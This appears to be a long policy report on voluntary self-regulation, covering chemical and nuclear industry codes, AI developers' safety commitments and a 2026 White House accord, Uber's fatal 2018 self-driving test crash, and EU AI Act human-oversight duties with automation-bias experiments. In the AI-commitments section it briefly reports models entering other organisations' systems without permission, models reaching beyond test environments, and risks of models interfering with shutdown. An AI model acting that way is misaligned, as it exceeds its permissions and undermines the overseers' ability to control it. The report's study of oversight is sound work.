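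Evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. Responsible Care modelled its certification on this standard, and members could combine the two audits. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful comparisons in which plants certified under ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than other plants, and another study that found no such link. But firms choose whether to seek ISO certification, so self-selection may explain the difference. Chemical companies could avoid Responsible Care certification only by leaving their association, so their experience is better evidence of what an audit adds.

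### Which firms keep a promise to police themselves

Firms also make such promises to governments. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for firms that look for, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which firms kept their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and checked whether the plants' compliance practices and results improved.

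Short and Toffel distinguish surveillance from explicit threats. Surveillance is how closely regulators watch a plant and its competitors, whatever the plant has promised. An explicit threat pushes a firm into making a promise, as when an agency tells firms to start auditing themselves or face sanctions. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if they and their competitors were under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat.

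Short and Toffel use firms' motivation to explain why these findings differ, even though surveillance and threats both rely on the fear of punishment. They argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a firm's sense that it ought to comply, and that a firm that signs under duress has little commitment to what it signed.

A simpler explanation is that a promise can remove the threat of a sanction. Suppose that promising to self-audit costs a firm $5,000 in paperwork, keeping the promise costs another $50,000, and the expected sanction is $60,000. The table shows the firm's total cost under two policies.

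| Firm's choice | Sanction only for firms that refuse to promise | Inspections of every plant, with a sanction unless it does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Promise and do nothing | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| Promise and do the work | $55,000 | $55,000 |

An empty promise is by far the cheapest choice for a firm under the first policy, but under the second the firm does best to keep its word. If the explanation is that threats destroy goodwill, an agency should avoid making them, but if the explanation is that nobody returns to check, the agency can threaten firms as long as it follows up.

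Self-selection may also contribute, because firms that sign up under threat are probably more reluctant than those that sign up without one. Some of these reluctant firms may still improve more than they would have without the threat, so a lower rate of follow-through among them does not prove that the threat did harm.

The carmakers' commitment seems to suggest the opposite, because their emissions fell fastest while the European Commission was threatening to legislate if they missed a checkpoint. But the Commission could measure the carmakers' progress from registration data, while regulators would find it much harder to tell whether a factory is searching diligently for its own violations.

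Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise. According to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, a companion paper by the same researchers also found that self-policing can help firms with good records but is unlikely to help those with a history of violations. These findings are discouraging for Responsible Care, which attracted companies that were dirtier than their peers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of firms' willingness to comply but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

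Regulators may nonetheless scrutinize firms less once they promise to regulate themselves. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than other chemical companies, and possibly more lenient ones. They focused on planned inspections because a plant's recent performance does not trigger them. The overall chance of an inspection did not fall, but members received significantly less regulatory attention. If Short and Toffel are right, inspectors were reducing the scrutiny that makes firms keep their promises.

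### What reviews of many programmes add

Evidence from other voluntary environmental programmes is only a little more favourable. Coglianese and Nash (2016) conclude in *Motivating Without Mandates* that when studies detect an effect, it is generally small. They consider voluntary programmes a modest supplement to regulation at best, because the most effective ones depend on strong community pressure and a threat of regulation.

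Researchers disagree even about single programmes. Innes and Sam, among others, credit the EPA's 33/50 programme with reducing pollution, while Gamper-Rabindran found it ineffective. Some of these disputes come from differences in method. Results also vary between programmes, partly because the programmes are designed differently. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, a dissertation that combines many studies, finds that programmes' rules can explain why two decades of research reached such different conclusions. The most recent synthesis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* by Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), covers 103 studies of 23 programmes and concentrates on how rigorous those rules are.

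However, stricter rules can deter firms from joining a voluntary programme. Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* that strictness affects a programme's adoption costs as well as its effectiveness and legitimacy. A strict code that led ten firms to cut pollution by 8% each would achieve less than a lax one that led 100 similar firms to cut it by 1% each. A binding duty avoids this trade-off because firms cannot stay out.

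*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2009), a review by Borck and Coglianese, distinguishes how well voluntary programmes work on their own from how well they work compared with mandatory regulation. The comparison with regulation is the one that matters when a binding duty becomes an encouraged practice, but studies of Responsible Care do not include it. Members and non-members were subject to the same pollution laws throughout, so the studies measure what a code adds to binding law. Without such law, a code might achieve more, because more easy improvements would remain, or less, because firms would have no inspectors to fear.

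### Codes that did change conduct

The best-known success is in American nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess one another's plants. Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement is hard to confirm statistically because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, nearly all firms in concentrated industries usually adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison.

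The institute had far fewer members than Responsible Care, which made free-riding less tempting. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $1 million and is worth $3 million to the industry. If 180 companies share the benefit equally, the one that pays gets back less than $17,000. If there are only two companies, it gets back $1.5 million and will act even if the other does nothing. A dominant company in an industry with many companies may do the same, which helps explain why the biggest chemical firms supported the code so readily.

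Regulation also limited competition among nuclear companies, so a careful company had less reason to fear that a careless one would undercut it.

A shared reputation is not enough by itself to make self-regulation work, since chemical companies had one too. King and Lenox contrast it with a shared fishery, where researchers have found many successful examples of self-regulation. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone, and publicity can't bring them back. But a trade association can repair its industry's reputation by changing what people think, without changing what the industry emits.

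Buyers can also enforce a code. The Forest Stewardship Council and the Marine Stewardship Council label wood and seafood after independent checks. A producer that loses the label may lose customers who look for it, which gives it a commercial reason to meet the standard even where the law does not require it. But producers that already meet the standard have the strongest reason to apply, since they get the label without changing anything. The chemical industry's code was meant to improve the public's opinion of the industry, yet the public rarely chooses between chemical companies, which sell much of their output to other manufacturers.

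In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists three features that effective programmes share. They rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially (often through outsiders), and have forums for revising the rules. Responsible Care's later experience suggests that outside evaluation achieves little without discipline. We don't know whether expulsion could have provided that discipline, because the association expelled no one in the years that researchers studied most closely.

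The nuclear institute could turn to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it did not need to rely on expulsion. It twice passed its own assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The most successful voluntary code in this literature depended on an authority with binding powers. If a legislature replaced a duty with an industry code and also took away the regulator's power to act, members would lose their reason to take the code seriously.

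## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers and self-driving car companies

Many of the safety promises made by AI developers and self-driving car companies in the United States are unenforceable. AI developers have mostly kept the promises that cost little or help sell a product, but few can show that they have kept the expensive ones. Uber relied on human operators to prevent crashes during its self-driving tests but rarely checked whether they were watching the road, and in 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Federal regulators had no nationwide count of self-driving car crashes until they made reporting compulsory in 2021.

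### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety of generative AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page document contained no penalties, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the document's own words. A company passed a test only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised; leaks and press reports did not count. The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best, passing 25 (83%), and Apple did worst, passing four (13%).

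| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Describe models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Study bias, privacy and harm to children, and empower safety teams | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
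| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders try to make models misbehave | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues score Palantir at zero in their text and at 100% in their tables. By either figure, companies published the least evidence for this commitment.

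The 92% score for marking AI content is too high because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received credit anyway. The eight that did averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Many of them already followed an industry standard for labelling content.

Companies were more likely to do the easy parts of a commitment than the hard parts. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, since a government-run consortium counted as one, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations. Eight had outsiders red-team their models, but only two showed that their tests covered every risk on the White House's list.

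### What a low score means

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, but a company may have done the work without publishing it. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the public reporting commitment. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, so a low score there is weak evidence of neglect. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies showed no such scheme covering their AI systems, and secrecy is a poor excuse for that. The 34% score for flaw reporting is therefore better evidence of broken promises than the 17% for protecting model weights.

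Vague wording made the scoring harder. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 combinations of company and test, whereas random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. One test was whether a company took steps to "protect children". Meta passed because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Companies could also interpret the promises loosely. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting security flaws but did not specify that it covered AI.

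The original July 2023 commitments were also narrow in scope. They applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, so they covered nothing the seven companies were already selling. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better. They also found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI. These are almost the same finding, because all six members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, was a smaller company outside the forum and scored only 37%. One company is limited evidence, but its score suggests that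 signing early mattered less than being a leading developer with staff to spare for safety work.

The study has no figures from before July 2023, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to reveal whether they changed their practices.

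The scores could still serve as a baseline for studying a downgrade from binding duties to voluntary commitments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place. The study's evidence ends three weeks before the order was rescinded, so researchers could repeat the scoring to see whether companies published less once they no longer had to report to the government.

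### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe and Asia each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework would set out which severe risks the company would test for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed, so they had little to do at first to keep the promise. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 all published theirs within about ten days of the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, and it is some of the clearest evidence that a voluntary promise can change AI companies' behavior, at least in what they publish. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version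 within three months but took about six. Mistral in France and Zhipu in China were among the signatories that had published no framework when the summit opened.

Companies can rewrite the safety frameworks they publish. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google tightened its framework that September by adding risks such as harmful manipulation and models that interfere with attempts to shut them down. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter protections as a precaution, before it had established that its framework required them. But in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if others carried on.

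OpenAI and Anthropic both justified loosening their promises by pointing to competitors. This is a form of the free-rider problem found in other voluntary agreements. A binding duty on every developer would weaken that argument, though it would not apply to developers in countries without such a law.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

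*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and guards against them hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Recent incidents prompted the concern about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

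The accord had no dates until the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments in the table below. The last column shows what an outsider could verify.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company identifies it |
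| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | That the meeting took place, if the company announces it |

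In early December 2026, none of these deadlines had passed, so an outsider could check only who had signed and what they had promised. By January it should be clear whether each company has announced a roadmap, the only step it can't take privately. It will take much longer to learn whether the controls work, because the auditors have no deadline.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. The American chemical industry's outside audits, which checked management systems rather than pollution, did not measurably cut emissions. Auditors under the AI accord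 are meant to assess whether the controls work, which could be a more demanding check than the chemical industry's if a company lets them test its models.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who must do what inside a company, and it now has deadlines. It does less to solve the problem Wang and colleagues found most serious, that outsiders cannot verify what companies do. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the company has no legal duty to publish their findings.

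There is also little threat of legislation behind the accord. The signatories accept that the government may eventually turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. European carmakers knew in 1998 which emissions figures might lead to a law, but AI companies have no such warning of what would follow if they miss the January deadline. The accord created no new legal requirements for the task force to enforce, although in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts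 work with a 120-day clock*.

The public can read the accord, but not another voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. This framework sets out how the government reviews the most advanced models. In September, a coalition letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Until the government does, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it.

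### Encouraging self-driving companies to explain themselves

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a person behind the wheel to take over if the system fails, so the safety promise in these tests depends on human oversight as well as technology.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets American safety standards for vehicles, but it had none for automated driving. In September 2017 it published a policy that encouraged developers to write a safety self-assessment. The policy listed 12 subjects to cover, including how the car detects objects, what it does when the system fails and how it records data. Developers did not have to follow the guidance or submit an assessment, and the assessments did not need NHTSA's approval. The list did not include supervising the people who monitored the cars during tests.

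Waymo, a sister company of Google, published the first assessment the following month. By November 2019 about 16 companies had published one, although more than 80 were testing self-driving vehicles in the United States. The number was low even though a company needed only to describe its precautions in its own words. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, considered that some assessments offered little useful information.

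Arizona's authorities did not make up for the lack of federal supervision. The state let companies test self-driving cars with few conditions. It had a committee to oversee the cars, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the committee met only twice. Investigators learned that neither the committee nor two state agencies had collected any information from companies to monitor safety.

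### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened:

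| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects the pedestrian but takes her for a vehicle, and later for an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to take over |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer left |

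The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While she looked down for those last five seconds, the car travelled almost 100 metres. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction largely to automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Experiments on human overseers have also found this tendency. A lack of training does not explain the crash, and the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed a three-week programme with written and driving tests, and Uber's course included practice with dummies standing in for pedestrians. She had also driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

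Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had a second operator in the passenger seat who took notes on how the car behaved. This person could also spot hazards or remind the driver to watch the road. Uber then gave drivers a tablet that made note-taking easier and stopped using second operators, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had more to do, and nobody else was in the car to notice if she picked up her phone. Uber made this change about five months before the crash, at almost the same time as NHTSA's policy of encouraging companies to describe their precautions.

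Other safeguards were missing, so safety depended on whether one person was paying attention. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere. In simulations of the crash with Volvo's braking active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also designed its own system not to brake hard in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash.

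### Rules that Uber did not enforce

Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos that could show whether its operators obeyed its phone ban, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The company's supervision looked reasonable on paper, since phone use at the wheel was grounds for dismissal and cameras in the cars filmed the operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. The operator in the Tempe crash had received an award for good performance a few months earlier, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of her before the crash.

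Uber also did not follow its drug-testing policy, which required tests before employment, at random and after a crash. The company never tested this operator, even after the pedestrian's death. A police expert saw no signs of impairment, so drugs probably did not contribute to the crash, but the missing tests show that Uber's written rules were a poor guide to its conduct. The company had no safety department and no manager who worked only on safety.

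This comes close to symbolic compliance, though Uber was mostly failing to enforce its own rules rather than complying with a law. It had already paid for the cameras, and a supervisor could have reviewed samples of the recordings at little extra cost. But no authority asked for the results of such reviews, and customers could not see them. Before the crash, Uber had little outside reason to look for violations that would force it to replace trained staff.

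The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash that killed a pedestrian, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in every car and limited the speed to 25 miles an hour. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had published its first safety self-assessment the month before, more than seven months after the crash. No law required most of these steps, but Uber took them after a death, a suspension and a federal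 investigation, so they are weak evidence of what encouragement alone can achieve.

### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB concluded that NHTSA should require self-assessments and evaluate them, including whether companies monitored their operators' attention. The evaluation matters more than the requirement, because an assessment filed by Uber in early 2018 could have truthfully described its training programme, its ban on phones and its cameras without revealing that the videos went unwatched. To find the problem, an evaluator would have had to ask how many hours of video Uber reviewed and what the reviewers found.

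In testimony prepared for the Senate in November 2019, the NTSB also voiced concern about the safety culture of the many other developers testing self-driving cars. It had investigated only Uber in depth, so this was more a warning than a finding. But it drew attention to a weakness of the voluntary policy, which gave regulators no way to tell which other companies shared Uber's problems.

### Compulsory crash reports

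In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. Unlike the self-assessments, these reports were binding, and companies that failed to comply could be fined more than $20,000 a day.

NHTSA published the first crash data in June 2022. In a little over ten months, companies had reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and 392 involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them from Tesla. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130 automated-driving crashes, and one caused a serious injury. Six people died in the driver-assistance crashes.

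These counts do not show which cars were safest. The companies did not have to report how far their cars had driven, and Tesla could detect many crashes remotely while some other carmakers depended on customers to tell them. But unlike the 16 voluntary essays, the order gave regulators a record of crashes from every company, including those that would have preferred not to report them.

A company can still file an incomplete report. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, a $500,000 fine for a false report. A company that left an embarrassing fact out of a voluntary self-assessment would not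 breach a reporting duty.

NHTSA weakened the crash-reporting duty in 2025 by giving companies five days to report serious crashes and excusing them from reporting some minor ones. Anyone comparing crash counts before and after that change will have to leave out the types of crashes that companies no longer need to report.

### Cheap, public and easy to check

The next table compares promises and encouraged practices from both industries. The costs are rough judgements. "Kept" means that companies published evidence, except in the last row, where it is based on what investigators found.

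| Practice | Likely cost | Can outsiders check it? | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what an AI model can do | Low, and helps sales | Yes | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a forum on AI safety | Low | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws in AI | Moderate | Yes | 8 of 16, at least in part |
| Publish a self-driving safety assessment | Low | Yes | About 16 of more than 80 |
| Test AI models for every listed risk | High | Only if the company publishes its tests | 2 of 16 |
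| Keep test drivers attentive | High with two people per car | No | Not by Uber in Tempe |

Part of this pattern comes from the method, since researchers who look for public evidence will find more of it for promises that companies keep in public. But the method cannot explain why half of the developers showed no scheme to reward people for reporting AI flaws, or why so few self-driving companies published an assessment.

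The self-assessments show that few companies may adopt a practice even when it is cheap, public and easy to check. One likely reason is that no company had promised to write one. NHTSA addressed its policy to the whole industry, whereas the White House persuaded particular companies to sign a list of commitments, and journalists could later ask each of them what it had done. Many self-driving companies were also little known and had no product on sale, so they had few customers to impress. Because the White House had chosen prominent companies that cared about their reputation, it is impossible to say how much signing itself affected their behavior.

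The promise that test drivers would stay attentive was the hardest for outsiders to check, but Uber could check it easily with video it already had. If AI companies follow the same pattern, most signatories of the 2026 accord will hire an auditor on time, because missing the deadline would be easy to report and embarrassing to explain. They will have much less reason to give that auditor the records most likely to reveal a problem.

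## Staff competence and human oversight in organisations that use AI

The EU's AI Act relies on people to catch the mistakes of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Firms that use these systems will have to provide human oversight by assigning people who can understand, question, override or stop the system while it is in use. Legislators postponed this duty in 2026 but did not make it voluntary. Experiments give little reason to think that general AI training makes people good at catching AI errors. Without any duty, firms would probably still teach their staff to use AI, because they profit from it. They have much less reason to pay for careful oversight, which mainly benefits applicants, borrowers and patients.

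### Two duties with different dates

The AI literacy duty applies to every firm that uses AI and requires only suitable measures. The oversight duty applies to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Under this duty, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

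The wording of Article 26 is closer to an obligation of result than the literacy duty is. If a firm sends a recruiter on a suitable course and the recruiter learns nothing, the firm may have met the literacy duty, but it still has no competent overseer. But Article 26 does not define how much competence is necessary, and it leaves firms free to organise their own resources.

Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They must also tell job applicants when such a system is used to help make decisions about them.

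None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wanted the rules to start once it decided that technical standards and compliance tools were ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Firms therefore know what the law will require and when. But legislators have already postponed the rules once, and some firms may wait to see whether they do so again.

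A provider that lawfully puts at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives a vendor a reason to release its hiring tool before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. It may also spare the vendor's customers the duty to provide competent overseers.

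### What the provider has to make possible

A recruiter cannot oversee a system that gives no way to question or stop it, so the law also puts a duty on providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design high-risk systems so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
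- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- bring the system to a safe stop

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that its division of duties does not match the causes of over-reliance on AI. The provider has to make the overseer aware of the bias, but over-reliance happens at the deployer and depends partly on motivation and how the deployer organises the work. For example, a recruiter may not have time to read the applications, and a provider's on-screen warning cannot change that.

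The awareness requirement is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the system, an authority may need to know what the right decision would have been, and in many cases nobody knows that. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a guideline on human oversight.

### Trained doctors still followed wrong advice

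*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got its ordinary suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

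Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

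The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped. But 20 hours of training did not make the doctors reliable overseers, and most firms would probably give a recruiter far less.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI-literacy intervention on people who ranked survival items with help from an AI assistant. The intervention had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The assistant gave worse advice when it repeated more of the user's own mistakes, which are presumably the ones a user is least likely to notice.

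Training seems to raise people's confidence more easily than their competence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who took a short role-playing course rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than 133 people in a control group. A firm could report such a result as proof that its course works. But in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on supervising AI agents, participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing their results from the previous round did not correct this.

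### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Hiring experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a biased system. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The table gives the results for well-paid occupations.

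| AI's recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants' chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

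Participants almost exactly matched the AI's bias when its hiring recommendations were moderately biased, and adopted most of the bias when it was severe. Experience of hiring and familiarity with AI in hiring made no detectable difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

The researchers made sure the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a clearly worse person, and using it to break a tie was not unreasonable in any single round. The bias becomes obvious only across many decisions. An overseer who checks applications one at a time could approve every decision and miss the bias.

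Even a hiring tool's combined results can hide bias. Stanford HAI describes data from a real hiring tool that had a significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the average across all jobs can look fair. A competent overseer would need figures for each kind of job, which requires access to data and statistical skill more than general knowledge of AI.

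The University of Washington (2025) reports that bias in the CV experiment dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, and suggests that companies include such tests in hiring training. Wilson and colleagues' own analysis gives weaker support for this. Taking the test first changed how participants treated high- and low-status jobs, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant.

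In 2023, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a system that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had one that used both. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the one that used gender and nationality could lead them to discriminate.

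The warning did not make participants more cautious. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but neither closely. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory system still turned a slight preference for women into a preference for men. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

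Changing the system therefore did more to reduce gender bias than warning its overseers. This weakens the case for relying on awareness, although the warning was about discrimination, not automation bias.

### What seems to help overseers

Many of the experiments may exaggerate the problem. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Many participants in the first nine were online workers who had no stake in the task and earn more by working fast. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. The doctors' trial is an exception, since diagnosis is part of a doctor's job, but the review gives some reason to expect less automation bias from an experienced recruiter than from an online worker.

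Other comparisons suggest that expertise helps. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label made errors in 66.0% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of automation bias was 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy and 9.0% among the general public. But people were not randomly assigned to be tutors or cadets, so self-selection could explain the differences. The cadets were also no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

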